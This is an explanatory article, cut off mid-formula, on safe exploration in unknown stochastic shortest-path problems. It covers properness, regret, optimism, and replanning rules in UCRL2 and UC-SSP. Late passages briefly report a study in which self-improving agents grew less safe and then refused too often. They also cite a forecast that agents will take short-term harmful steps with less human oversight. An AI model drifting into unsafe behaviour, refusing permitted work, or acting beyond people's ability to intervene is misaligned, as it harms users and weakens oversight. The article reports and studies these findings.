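# Safe Exploration in Unknown Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems: Keeping Total Cost Bounded While the Agent Learns to Reach Its Goal

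## What is a stochastic shortest-path problem, and what does the agent not know?

A stochastic shortest-path problem (SSP) is a mathematical model of a task that has no time limit and ends only when an agent reaches a goal state. The agent moves between states, incurs a cost at each step, and aims to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Car navigation, robotic manipulation, game playing and internet routing all fit this model. "Stochastic" means that an action determines only the probabilities of what happens next, so two attempts with the same choices can differ in length and cost.

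An agent that knows those probabilities faces a planning problem whose theory is decades old. Learning is harder because the agent has to discover the probabilities by acting, and it incurs a cost at every step. It may also settle on behaviour that never leads to the goal, in which case its total cost grows without limit. Safe exploration here means learning to reach the goal while keeping the total cost finite and, if possible, close to that of a fully informed agent.

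Eaton and Zadeh posed the stochastic shortest-path problem in 1962 as a pursuit problem, in which the goal is to intercept a target that moves randomly among finitely many states in the least expected time. It was later called the "first passage problem" and "transient programming". *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) gave the problem its present name and proved the results that work on learning still relies on.

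### States, actions and policies

An SSP is a kind of Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty, with finitely many states and actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities make up the transition model. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Once the agent reaches the goal state $g$, it stays there and incurs no further cost. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the initial state until the agent reaches $g$, however long that takes.

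A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind is stationary and deterministic, meaning a fixed table with one action for each state, which the agent follows no matter how long the episode has already lasted. The cost-to-go of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the total cost the agent should expect to pay if it starts at $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big],$$

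where $C_t$ is the cost of the $t$-th step, and is zero once the agent has reached the goal. The cost-to-go can be infinite, and a very small example shows how. Take one non-goal state and two actions. "Try" costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.2; otherwise the agent stays where it is. "Wait" costs 0.1 and never reaches the goal. One can picture a robot at a jammed door, where each push takes effort and standing still takes almost none.

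If the agent always tries, each attempt costs 1 and leaves it in the same state with probability 0.8. Its expected total cost therefore satisfies $V = 1 + 0.8V$, which gives $V = 5$. If it always waits, each step costs only a tenth as much, but the total after $n$ steps is $0.1n$, which grows without bound.

### Proper and improper policies

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. "Always try" is proper and "always wait" is improper. A policy that reaches the goal 99 times in 100 and otherwise circles forever is also improper. If every step costs something, the expected cost of that policy is infinite, because its total cost grows without limit whenever it circles forever.

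Proper policies also finish in finite expected time. With $S$ non-goal states, a proper policy has some probability $\rho > 0$ of reaching the goal within $S$ steps, wherever it starts. The chance that it is still running after $nS$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\rho)^n$, and the expected time is at most $S/\rho$. For "always try", $S = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, so the bound is 5 steps, which here is exact. (This needs a finite number of states. For infinite state spaces, Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, builds finite expected time into the definition.)

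### Deadlines, discounts and averages

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, concerns models in which a policy's cost cannot be infinite. Replacing an SSP with one of these models causes problems, as the try/wait example shows.

In a fixed-horizon problem, every episode lasts at most $H$ steps. Suppose a designer cuts episodes off at $H = 30$, with no penalty for missing the goal. The best plan is then to wait for all 30 steps, which costs 3, whereas trying until success or the cut-off costs about 4.99. A longer horizon helps only partly, since the optimal plan still switches to waiting once 45 steps remain. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020) warn in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that, with any finite cut-off, a learning algorithm may converge to a policy that is wrong for the real task.

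A discounted problem multiplies the cost of the step $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1, so distant costs hardly count. With $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting forever has a discounted cost of $0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$, while trying has one of $1/(1-0.8\cdot 0.95) \approx 4.17$. Waiting has the lower discounted cost for every $\gamma$ below about 0.978. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, also notes that in planning with discounting, a policy that cycles forever has a finite cost, which can be lower than the cost of the best policy that reaches the goal.

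The average-cost criterion ranks policies by their long-run cost per step. Waiting averages 0.1. If the environment returns the agent to the start in one zero-cost step after each success, trying costs 5 every 6 steps on average, or about 0.83 per step, so this criterion also favors waiting. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and their co-authors use a two-action example of this kind to show that an algorithm designed for average cost can end up with a policy that never reaches the goal. The conflict disappears if all steps cost the same, because the policy with the lowest total cost is then also the fastest.

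SSPs include fixed-horizon and discounted problems as special cases. A fixed-horizon problem becomes an SSP if the state includes the step number and every action at step $H$ leads to the goal. A discounted problem becomes an SSP if the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, a reduction that Hansen describes. The episode then continues past $t$ steps with probability $\gamma^t$, so a cost $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$ in the expected total, just as it does under discounting.

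Every policy is proper in both constructions, which is why the substitution fails in the other direction. Discounting the try/wait problem at $\gamma = 0.95$ amounts to giving "wait" a 5% chance per step of ending the episode, but in the real problem, waiting never ends it.

### When the best policy is a proper one

It is not obvious that the cheapest policy in an SSP reaches the goal at all, or that a fixed table of actions is good enough. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved both under two conditions (for finitely many actions; their version also covers some infinite action sets):

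- **Reachability.** At least one proper policy exists.
- **Infinite cost of failure.** Every improper policy has infinite cost-to-go from at least one state.

Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs*, note that reachability holds exactly when every state has a route to the goal. Such routes are clearly necessary. They are also sufficient, because a policy can choose in each state an action with a positive chance of bringing the agent one transition closer to the goal. This policy has a positive chance of finishing within $S$ steps from any state, so it is proper. Infinite cost of failure holds whenever every step has a positive cost, since an improper policy takes infinitely many steps in expectation from some state. The condition can fail if some steps have zero cost.

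Under these conditions, the optimal cost-to-go $V^\star$ is the unique solution of the Bellman equation,

$$V^\star(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\star(s') \Big\} \quad \text{for every non-goal state } s,$$

with $V^\star(g) = 0$. In words: the cheapest way on from $s$ is the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected remaining cost. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a minimising action in every state, and there is always an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and proper. No policy that changes its choices over time can do better.

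For the example, the equation is $V = \min\{1 + 0.8V,\; 0.1 + V\}$. No finite number equals itself plus 0.1, so the minimum must be the term for trying. Solving $V = 1 + 0.8V$ gives $V^\star = 5$. Waiting once and then trying has an expected cost of 5.1.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also proved that value iteration, which starts from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, converges to $V^\star$. Convergence can be slow at first. From a guess of 0, the example produces 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and waiting looks like the better action for 45 rounds. After that, trying looks better, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining error. The 45 matches the deadline calculation because $H$ rounds from zero compute the lowest possible cost of $H$ steps. In a discounted problem, every round shrinks the gap between two guesses by a fixed factor. Here, two guesses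 below 4.4 both rise by 0.1, so the gap stays the same. An SSP has the shrinking property in general only when all its policies are proper, so proofs for discounted problems do not carry over directly.

For learning, perhaps the most useful of the 1991 results is a test for properness. Take a policy $\pi$ and suppose that someone can find finite numbers $J(s)$, with $J(g) = 0$, such that

$$J(s) \;\ge\; c(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J(s') \quad \text{for every non-goal state } s.$$

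Then $\pi$ is proper, and its true cost-to-go is at most $J$. We can read $J(s)$ as a budget that covers the next step and leaves, on average, enough to continue from the state where the agent lands. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) gives the full proof, which goes as follows.

1. Apply the inequality $k$ times. The budget $J(s)$ is at least the expected cost of the first $k$ steps plus the expected budget at the state the agent has then reached.
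2. There are finitely many states, so the leftover budget cannot fall below some fixed number. The expected cost of the first $k$ steps therefore stays under one ceiling for all $k$.
3. The total expected cost is then finite from every state. An improper policy would have infinite cost from at least one of them, so $\pi$ is proper.
4. Because $\pi$ is proper, the probability of still being short of the goal tends to zero, and so does the leftover budget. What remains is $V^\pi(s) \le J(s)$.

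For "always try", $J = 6$ passes the test, since $6 \ge 1 + 0.8 \cdot 6 = 5.8$. For "always wait", no finite $J$ passes, because the test requires $J \ge 0.1 + J$. In the first case, $J = 6$ overestimates the true cost of trying, but an overestimate is enough. This helps a learning agent, which never has the exact costs-to-go but may be able to supply an overestimate.

Later work has loosened the conditions somewhat. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, require a route to the goal from every state and no transition cycle of negative cost. But the two conditions from 1991 remain the usual starting point, and *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), a paper on a learning algorithm, uses them.

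### What the agent has to learn, and how to score it

The agent knows the states, the actions and the goal, but not the transition model. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, assume that it also knows the costs. Other authors assume that the costs are unknown, which adds no major difficulty as long as the agent knows their range. With known costs, the agent in the try/wait problem knows that trying costs 1 and waiting costs 0.1. It does not know that trying reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and waiting with probability 0, and it cannot infer from the costs that waiting is useless.

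The agent plays $K$ episodes, all from the same initial state $s_{\text{init}}$. Its score is the regret, the cost it actually paid minus what the best proper policy would pay in expectation:

$$R_K = \big(X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_K\big) - K\,V^\star(s_{\text{init}}),$$

where $X_k$ is the total cost of all the steps the agent took in episode $k$. If any episode never ends, the regret is infinite by definition. A finite bound on regret is therefore also a guarantee that the agent reaches the goal every time.

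The first term deliberately measures the cost the agent actually incurs. In fixed-horizon problems, regret often compares the expected cost of the chosen policy with that of the best one. Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that this comparison would not work in an SSP, because an agent that chose an improper policy even once would immediately incur infinite regret, even if it dropped the policy after ten steps and lost very little.

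In the example, an agent that always tries has an expected regret of zero, but its actual regret varies by chance. The cost of one episode has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 100 episodes cost about 500, with a standard deviation of about 45. Over $K$ episodes, the standard deviation grows as $\sqrt{K}$. An agent that waits ten steps before trying adds 1 to the cost of every episode, so its expected regret is $K$. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than $K$, ideally like $\sqrt{K}$, because the average excess cost per episode then tends to zero.

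However, low regret does not guarantee that any single policy the agent used can safely be run alone. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) observe in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* that an algorithm may switch policies several times within an episode, and that possibly none of those policies is proper, even though the agent reaches the goal.

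### Four numbers that measure difficulty

Regret bounds depend on the task's cost and length for an agent that already knows the environment. Here $\pi^\star$ is the best proper policy, and $T^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of steps that $\pi$ needs to reach the goal from $s$.

- $B_\star = \max_s V^\star(s)$ is the expected cost of the best proper policy from the worst starting state.
- $T_\star = \max_s T^{\pi^\star}(s)$ is the expected number of steps the same policy needs from its worst starting state.
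- $D = \max_s \min_\pi T^\pi(s)$, the SSP-diameter, is the expected number of steps from the worst state under the policy that gets to the goal fastest, whatever it costs.
- $c_{\min} = \min_{s,a} c(s,a)$ is the smallest cost of any single step.

Many papers also use $B_\star$ and $T_\star$ for upper bounds on these quantities, since an agent rarely has the exact values. *Policy Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Chen, Luo and Rosenberg, 2022) and *Stochastic Shortest Path with Sparse Adversarial Costs* (Johnson, Rumi and colleagues, 2025) measure $T_\star$ from the initial state only.

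When costs lie between 0 and 1, the four numbers are tied together:

$$B_\star \;\le\; D \;\le\; T_\star \;\le\; \frac{B_\star}{c_{\min}}.$$

The fastest policy takes at most $D$ expected steps from any state, and each step costs at most 1, so its expected cost is at most $D$. The best proper policy costs no more than that, so $B_\star \le D$. Since $D$ is the time of the fastest policy and $T_\star$ is the time of one particular policy, $D \le T_\star$. Each step of $\pi^\star$ costs at least $c_{\min}$, so if $c_{\min} > 0$, its expected number of steps is at most its expected cost divided by $c_{\min}$.

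In the try/wait problem, the best policy is to try every time. It costs 5, so $B_\star = 5$. Each attempt costs 1, so the policy also takes 5 steps, and $T_\star = 5$. No policy gets there faster, since waiting only adds steps, so $D = 5$. With $c_{\min} = 0.1$, the final bound is 50, ten times too large, because $c_{\min}$ is the cost of waiting, which the best policy never does.

$B_\star$, $D$ and $T_\star$ can all differ. Suppose the two actions are instead a fast one, which costs 1 per step and succeeds with probability 0.5, and a slow one, which costs 0.1 per step and succeeds with probability 0.1. In expectation, the fast action takes 2 steps and costs 2 in total, while the slow action takes 10 steps and costs 1. The slow action is therefore optimal, and $B_\star = 1$, $D = 2$, $T_\star = 10$. Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, stress that the gap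 between $B_\star$ and $T_\star$ can be arbitrarily large, so a bound in terms of $T_\star$ may be far weaker than one in terms of $B_\star$.

### Optimism and confidence sets

Most learning algorithms for SSPs estimate the transition model by counting. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times and reached $s'$ on $n$ of them, its estimate of $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is $n/N$. Because this estimate is never exact, the agent also keeps a confidence set, which contains every transition model close enough to the counts that the data do not rule it out. Concentration inequalities bound how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, so they determine how wide the set must be to contain the true model with high probability. The width shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

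Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 tries. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.34 for the success probability. After 2,000 successes in 10,000 tries, the upper end falls to about 0.21.

The agent still has to choose one policy, and it does so by optimism, which means planning as if the unknown parts of the environment were as favourable as the data plausibly allow. It searches over all pairs of a policy and a model in the confidence set, and follows the policy from the pair with the lowest expected cost. For the policy of always trying, which has a true cost of 5, the optimistic cost is about $1/0.34 \approx 3$ after 100 tries and about 4.7 after 10,000.

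If the confidence set contains the true model, the optimistic cost cannot exceed $V^\star$, because the best proper policy paired with the true model is among the options searched. So if the agent incurs a cost above $V^\star$, that cost also exceeds what its plan predicted. Its regret is therefore at most the total error of its predictions, and those errors tend to shrink as it revisits the states and actions that caused them. A low optimistic cost also leads the agent to try actions it has rarely taken, which is how it explores.

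Instead of searching over models, Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues make the agent optimistic by subtracting an exploration bonus from the estimated costs, with a larger bonus for actions with less data. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Finite-Horizon Approximation and Efficient Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path*, require only that, with high probability, the agent's estimate of the cost of taking any action and then continuing optimally does not exceed the true value.

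The argument is also harder to complete in an SSP than in a discounted or fixed-horizon problem. In a discounted problem, the discount factor reduces the effect of an estimation error, and in a fixed-horizon problem, the error has no effect after the episode ends. An SSP has neither safeguard, so a small error in one probability can enter the calculation at every step of an episode of unknown length. For a policy such as "always wait", that error can make the predicted cost finite when the real cost is infinite.

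## How can learning make the cost infinite, and why is that a safety problem?

Suppose the agent at the jammed door has no data yet, tries three times and fails each time. The chance of this is $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The agent now estimates the probability that trying succeeds as 0/3. It has never seen waiting succeed either, so in its estimated model no action leads to the goal and every policy has infinite cost.

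An agent cannot choose between policies that all have infinite cost, so a designer might have it plan a fixed number of steps ahead, say 1,000. That is more than enough in the true model, where trying becomes the better first action once the agent looks more than 46 steps ahead. But in the estimated model, trying for 1,000 steps costs 1,000 and waiting costs 100, so the agent waits. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because for any number of steps $H$, trying costs $H$ and waiting costs $0.1H$.

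The mistake is permanent because waiting produces data only about waiting. The estimate for trying stays at 0/3, so the agent makes the same decision however often it replans. After $n$ waits, its total cost is $3 + 0.1n$, which reaches 5, the expected cost for an informed agent, at the twentieth wait and keeps growing. The expected cost of learning this way is therefore infinite, and would be even if the chance of getting stuck were one in a million.

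Optimism prevents this failure. Three failures in three tries are compatible with a success probability as high as 0.63 (at 95% confidence), so an optimistic agent still considers trying worthwhile. But optimism can lead to the same behaviour for a different reason. Before the agent has any data, the most favourable model has both actions reaching the goal in one step. Waiting would then cost 0.1 and trying 1, so the agent starts by waiting. After 29 waits without success, the 95% upper bound on the success probability of waiting falls below 0.1, so the optimistic cost of waiting rises above 1 and trying looks better.

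By then the agent's total cost is only 2.9, but the correction works only if the agent replans during the episode. If it waits for the episode to end, it never replans, because the episode never ends. Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out that optimistic policies may be improper while the agent has rarely tried some actions. Keeping one policy for a whole episode, as is normal in fixed-horizon learning, therefore fails in an SSP, and the algorithms need a rule for interrupting a policy.

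### What a fixed horizon would have limited

In a fixed-horizon problem, neither mistake could cost more than a known amount. An episode lasts at most $H$ steps and each step costs at most 1, so $K$ episodes cost at most $HK$, however badly the agent behaves. With $H = 30$, for example, a hundred episodes cost at most 3,000. Regret therefore grows at most linearly in $K$, even if the agent learns nothing.

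Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path* that linear regret is trivial with a fixed horizon, whereas in an SSP it takes work to ensure that regret is even finite. Their regret bound is therefore informative even for $K = 1$, where it limits how long the agent takes to reach the goal for the first time. A fixed-horizon learner can also follow a bad policy for its first hundred episodes and make up for it, on average, over the next million, but an SSP learner stuck in an endless episode has no later episodes in which to recover.

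An agent that picks its actions at random avoids infinite cost. Hansen states that the uniform random policy is proper in every SSP. This holds because every state has a route to the goal, and a random agent always has some chance of following it. At the door, such an agent succeeds with probability 0.1 per step, so it takes 10 steps on average and its expected cost is 5.5, barely more than the optimum.

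That looks good only because the door example has a single state. In a corridor of 20 states, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, an informed agent reaches the end in 20 steps. A random agent has to pick the right action 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. The expected cost is finite but too high for a robot to survive.

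Early theoretical work found this kind of blow-up in learning algorithms too. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe earlier results in which reinforcement learning without prior knowledge takes at least exponential time to reach a goal, even in a deterministic environment. They proved that the same algorithms become tractable with a small change, either giving every action a cost or initializing the value estimates differently. An SSP with positive costs already includes the first change. The exponential cost therefore comes from undirected exploration, and a better algorithm can avoid it.

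### Two traps that better data do not remove

In the cases so far, the agent failed because it knew too little. Even with a perfect transition model, it can fail to reach the goal if the quantity it minimises does not require it to.

One such trap is a cycle of zero cost. If waiting at the door is free, an agent that waits forever incurs no cost, 5 less than under the best proper policy. The Bellman equation becomes $V = \min\{1 + 0.8V,\; V\}$, and every number up to 5 solves it, so the equation no longer determines the right answer. Value iteration that starts at 0 stays there. Cohen and colleagues (2021) warn that any algorithm that short-sightedly minimises accumulated cost may get caught in such a cycle.

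This is also why the definition of regret includes a penalty for episodes that never end. Without it, the agent that waits at zero cost would have a regret of $-5$ and appear to beat the optimum.

A standard fix is to raise every cost below some small $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ during planning. Endless loops then have infinite cost again, and the best proper policy costs at most $\epsilon T_\star$ more per episode. However, the added cost builds up slowly. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agent has to wait 5,000 steps before its planning cost reaches 5, which is what trying would have cost. Very small real costs cause the same delay.

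The other trap is the average-cost criterion, under which waiting was already better than trying in the door example. Tarbouriech and colleagues give a deterministic example with only one non-goal state. In that state, action $a_1$ stays put at cost $c_{\min}$, and action $a_2$ goes straight to the goal at cost $c_{\max}$, which is more than twice $c_{\min}$. The best SSP policy is $a_2$.

But if the task restarts in a free step after each success, $a_2$ costs an average of $c_{\max}/2$ per step, which is more than the $c_{\min}$ per step of repeating $a_1$. The policy with the lowest average cost per step therefore never finishes the task, and more data only makes the agent more confident in that policy.

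Tarbouriech and colleagues use the example to explain why an existing algorithm, UCRL2, is not enough. UCRL2 learns to optimise long-run averages, and it replans whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles, so it eventually interrupts an improper policy. When all steps cost the same, this works, and they prove a regret bound for it. But interruption helps only if the agent then plans to reach the goal, and when costs differ, UCRL2 may interrupt the loop on $a_1$, replan, and choose $a_1$ again.

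### Convergence in the limit and cost along the way

For decades, the main theoretical result about learning in SSPs was that certain algorithms converge. The best known of them is Watkins's Q-learning, which keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action as an estimate of the cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and continuing optimally. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ at cost $c$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[\, c + \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big],$$

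where the step size $\alpha$ shrinks over time. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values if every policy reaches the goal. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, extended the result to problems with improper policies, under the two conditions from 1991, provided that the estimates stay bounded. He could show that they do when costs are non-negative and the estimates start at zero or above. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* later proved boundedness for the standard models in general, which completed the argument.

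The theorem requires the learner to sample every action in every state infinitely often. It sets no limit on what the learner pays in the meantime, and the gap between the two can be as wide as one likes. Imagine an agent at the door that tries once, and after its $k$-th failure in an episode waits $2^k$ steps before trying again. It keeps trying until it succeeds, so every episode ends with probability 1. Over many episodes it takes both actions infinitely often, and its estimates converge to the correct values of 5 for trying and 5.1 for waiting. But the $k$-th round of waiting costs $0.1 \cdot 2^k$ and happens with probability $0.8^k$, so the expected cost of waiting in each episode is

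$$\sum_{k \ge 1} 0.8^k \cdot 0.1 \cdot 2^k \;=\; 0.1 \sum_{k \ge 1} 1.6^k \;=\; \infty.$$

So Q-learning converges to the right answer here, even though the expected cost of every episode is infinite. Nobody would choose this schedule, but it satisfies the theorem's conditions.

Guin and Bhatnagar (2025) give the same kind of guarantee in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*. They propose algorithms that learn a policy and its costs at two different speeds, and prove that the table-based versions converge with probability 1 to values within any chosen distance of the optimum. Their proofs assume that every policy is proper, which rules out "always wait" from the beginning, and that the updates for each state and action never become too rare. They expect the table-based results to extend to problems with improper policies.

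There are practical reasons to settle for convergence. Guin and Bhatnagar note that methods that estimate the transition model require heavy computation, and their own algorithms do not need a model. In their experiments, the table-based versions outperformed Q-learning. Convergence may well be enough if only the policy at the end of training matters. A regret bound instead limits how much the agent's total cost exceeds the optimal policy's expected total after $K$ episodes, for every $K$ including the first.

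### Costs that later good behaviour does not refund

Regret is the total cost the agent has incurred beyond the optimal policy's expected cost. Later behaviour can't reduce it in expectation, because no policy has a lower expected cost than the optimal one. Suppose an agent spends 5,000 steps waiting at the door in its first episode, incurring an excess cost of 500, and acts optimally from then on. After 10,000 episodes its average excess is 0.05 per episode, and by any long-run measure it has mastered the task, but the total excess is still 500. That excess is waste if cost represents battery charge or delay, but if it represents wear or collisions, it is damage to the robot that someone has to repair.

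*SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for training physical robots with a backup controller that steps in before a fall, and cites hardware damage and experimental cost as the reasons for it. The paper demonstrates a reduction in falls, but the claim of less damage is an inference from that result. The method relies on a hand-designed safe region and a backup controller that can fail.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, had already listed safe exploration among its problems. It describes exploration as taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. In an Atari game the worst outcome is lost points, but a robot helicopter can crash. The agenda criticises two standard approaches, random actions and optimism about the unknown, because neither is designed to avoid danger. It adds that an agent which explores by following one coherent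 plan for a long time could do more harm than one that acts at random. The door example is a small case of this. The random agent incurs a cost of 5.5, while the cost for the agent that keeps following its plan to wait grows without limit.

In 2016, designers usually hard-coded an escape manoeuvre, which works if they can list in advance what might go wrong. More recently, researchers have expected agents to keep learning in places where designers cannot make such a list. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will learn mainly from their own actions in the world, over months or years, and will sometimes take steps that are harmful in the short term for the sake of a distant goal. They acknowledge that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, but argue that it also has safety benefits, because such an agent can adapt to broken hardware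 and people can correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. Whether that trial and error is acceptable depends on how much cost the errors add before people correct the reward.

One alternative is to finish learning before deployment. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) rejects the argument that a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer. When the world changes, such a policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a reasonable argument for learning during deployment, but standard regret bounds for SSPs assume that the transition probabilities never change. Faster changes in the environment therefore strengthen the case for continued learning while weakening what these bounds guarantee about its cost.

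More experience does not always make behaviour safer either. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves from their own experience for up to 800 steps, and found that they became less safe even when the experience was harmless. Adding experience of refusing requests reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often. These agents are very different from a table-based SSP learner, so the finding does not contradict the regret bounds, but it counts against the informal hope that early costs lead to safe behaviour later.

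Stopping is not always safe either. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) concludes that a robot learning on physical hardware must pause exploration if no available trial allows it to continue safely. In an SSP, pausing is itself an action. It costs 0.1 per step at the door, and an agent that pauses forever has failed at the task. The SSP model also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake and still reach the goal. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), most work on sequential decisions also assumes that mistakes are recoverable.

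### When early cost hardly matters

Many reinforcement learning agents train in simulation, where a crash only uses up some computing time and a programmer can end an endless episode by resetting it. One could argue that the final policy is what matters for these agents, and that practitioners don't need a bound on the cost of learning. Tsitsiklis explicitly allows the data for Q-learning to come from either a simulation or experiments on the real system.

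The objection is sound if the simulator is accurate enough that its best policy also works in reality, and if the agent has stopped learning by the time it is deployed. Even a small error can violate the first condition. Suppose a simulator of the door correctly gives each try a 0.2 probability of success, but lets the door open by itself with probability 0.03 per step, which the real door never does. Waiting in the simulator then costs $0.1/0.03 \approx 3.3$ in expectation, less than the 5 for trying. An agent that learns perfectly in this simulator learns to wait, and at the real door its cost is infinite. Any error above 0.02 in the probability of the door opening by itself has the same effect.

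*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but predicts that some will always have to happen in the real world because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. Silver and Sutton also observe that the agents that mastered board games and video games in simulation did not transfer to open-ended real-world problems.

A compromise is to split exploration between a model and the real system. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tries potentially unsafe behaviour only in a model learned from data. In the real system, it tracks the accumulated cost and switches to a known safe policy when it would otherwise risk exceeding a budget. This requires a safe policy from the start. In an SSP, this would be a policy already known to reach the goal. In the jammed-door example, an agent with such a policy would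 already know that trying the door works, so it would have nothing left to learn.

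## How can an agent abandon a policy that may never finish?

An agent observes only that it has not reached the goal yet. This also happens under good policies, so it does not show that a policy is improper. Trying the jammed door, for example, fails 20 times in a row in about one episode in 87. If a rule interrupts policies too early, the agent keeps abandoning ones that would have worked, and if it interrupts too late, the agent takes many useless steps.

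### Replanning when the data double

UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) follows one optimistic policy during each epoch. An epoch ends when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state doubles, or when the agent takes an action in a state for the first time. The agent then replans.

This rule eventually stops any improper policy. There are finitely many states, so an agent that never reaches the goal must keep returning to some of them until one of its counts doubles. An epoch that begins after $t$ steps lasts at most $t + S$ steps. The rule also doesn't interrupt too often, because each count can double only about $\log_2 T$ times in $T$ steps, which allows roughly $SA \log_2 T$ epochs in total.

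The optimistic agent at the door needs 29 failed waits before it estimates that trying is better than waiting. Under the doubling rule it replans only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 waits, so it switches to trying after the 32nd, at a cost of 3.2 instead of 2.9.

When every step costs 1, this rule is enough for UCRL2. Tarbouriech and colleagues show this by recasting the SSP as an average-reward problem. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it is at the goal, and its next step takes it back to the start. A policy that reaches the goal in $\tau$ steps on average earns one reward every $\tau + 1$ steps, so its average reward is $1/(\tau+1)$. The policy with the highest average reward is therefore the fastest, and with equal costs the fastest policy is also the cheapest. If both actions at the door cost 1, trying earns an average of $1/6$ per step and waiting earns nothing.

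The two kinds of regret convert exactly. Suppose $K$ episodes take $T_K$ steps, including one step per episode for the return to the start. The total cost is $T_K - K$, so with $V^\star$ short for $V^\star(s_{\text{init}})$ the regret is

$$R_K = T_K - (V^\star + 1)K = (V^\star + 1)\left(\frac{T_K}{V^\star + 1} - K\right).$$

The last bracket is the reward that the best policy would have earned in $T_K$ steps minus the reward that the agent did earn. UCRL2 comes with a bound on exactly this shortfall. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $K$,

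$$R_K \le 34\,(V^\star+1)\, D S \sqrt{A\, T_K \log (T_K/\delta)}.$$

This is useful only if $T_K$ is finite. It is, because the bound on the shortfall holds at every step, including in the middle of an episode. If an episode never ended, the shortfall would grow in proportion to the number of steps $T$ and eventually exceed the bound, which grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. So every episode ends. Tarbouriech and colleagues derive that $T_K$ is at most $2(V^\star+1)K$ plus a term that does not depend on $K$, so the regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

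The bound's constants are large. For the door with equal costs ($S=1$, $A=2$, $V^\star = D = 5$) and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes about 20 million episodes before the bound guarantees a regret per episode below 5, which is an informed agent's expected cost per episode. The theorem does establish how fast regret grows and that every episode ends.

The doubling rule also has a weakness even when all costs are equal. The time a policy can run depends on how much data the agent has rather than on how long the task should take. An agent that has taken an action 5,000 times in some state may take it there 5,000 more times before that count triggers a new plan.

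### Two phases and a pivot horizon

Tarbouriech and colleagues designed UC-SSP for problems with unequal costs, where UCRL2 can fail. It was the first algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $K$ in general SSPs. UC-SSP plans for total cost and derives its time limit from the plan.

Each episode starts in phase 1. The agent computes the policy with the lowest optimistic cost and follows it for at most $H$ steps, a limit that the paper calls the pivot horizon. If the agent reaches the goal in time, the episode ends. Otherwise, phase 2 begins from the agent's current state.

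In phase 2 the agent updates its estimates, replaces the real costs with a cost of 1 per step, and computes a new optimistic policy, which is the one that looks fastest. This attempt also has a pivot horizon. If the agent hasn't reached the goal by then, it updates its estimates and tries again, repeating this until it reaches the goal. The next episode starts in phase 1.

The planning works as follows. For each state and action, the confidence set contains the transition probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

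$$\beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{8S\log(2AN/\delta)}{N}},$$

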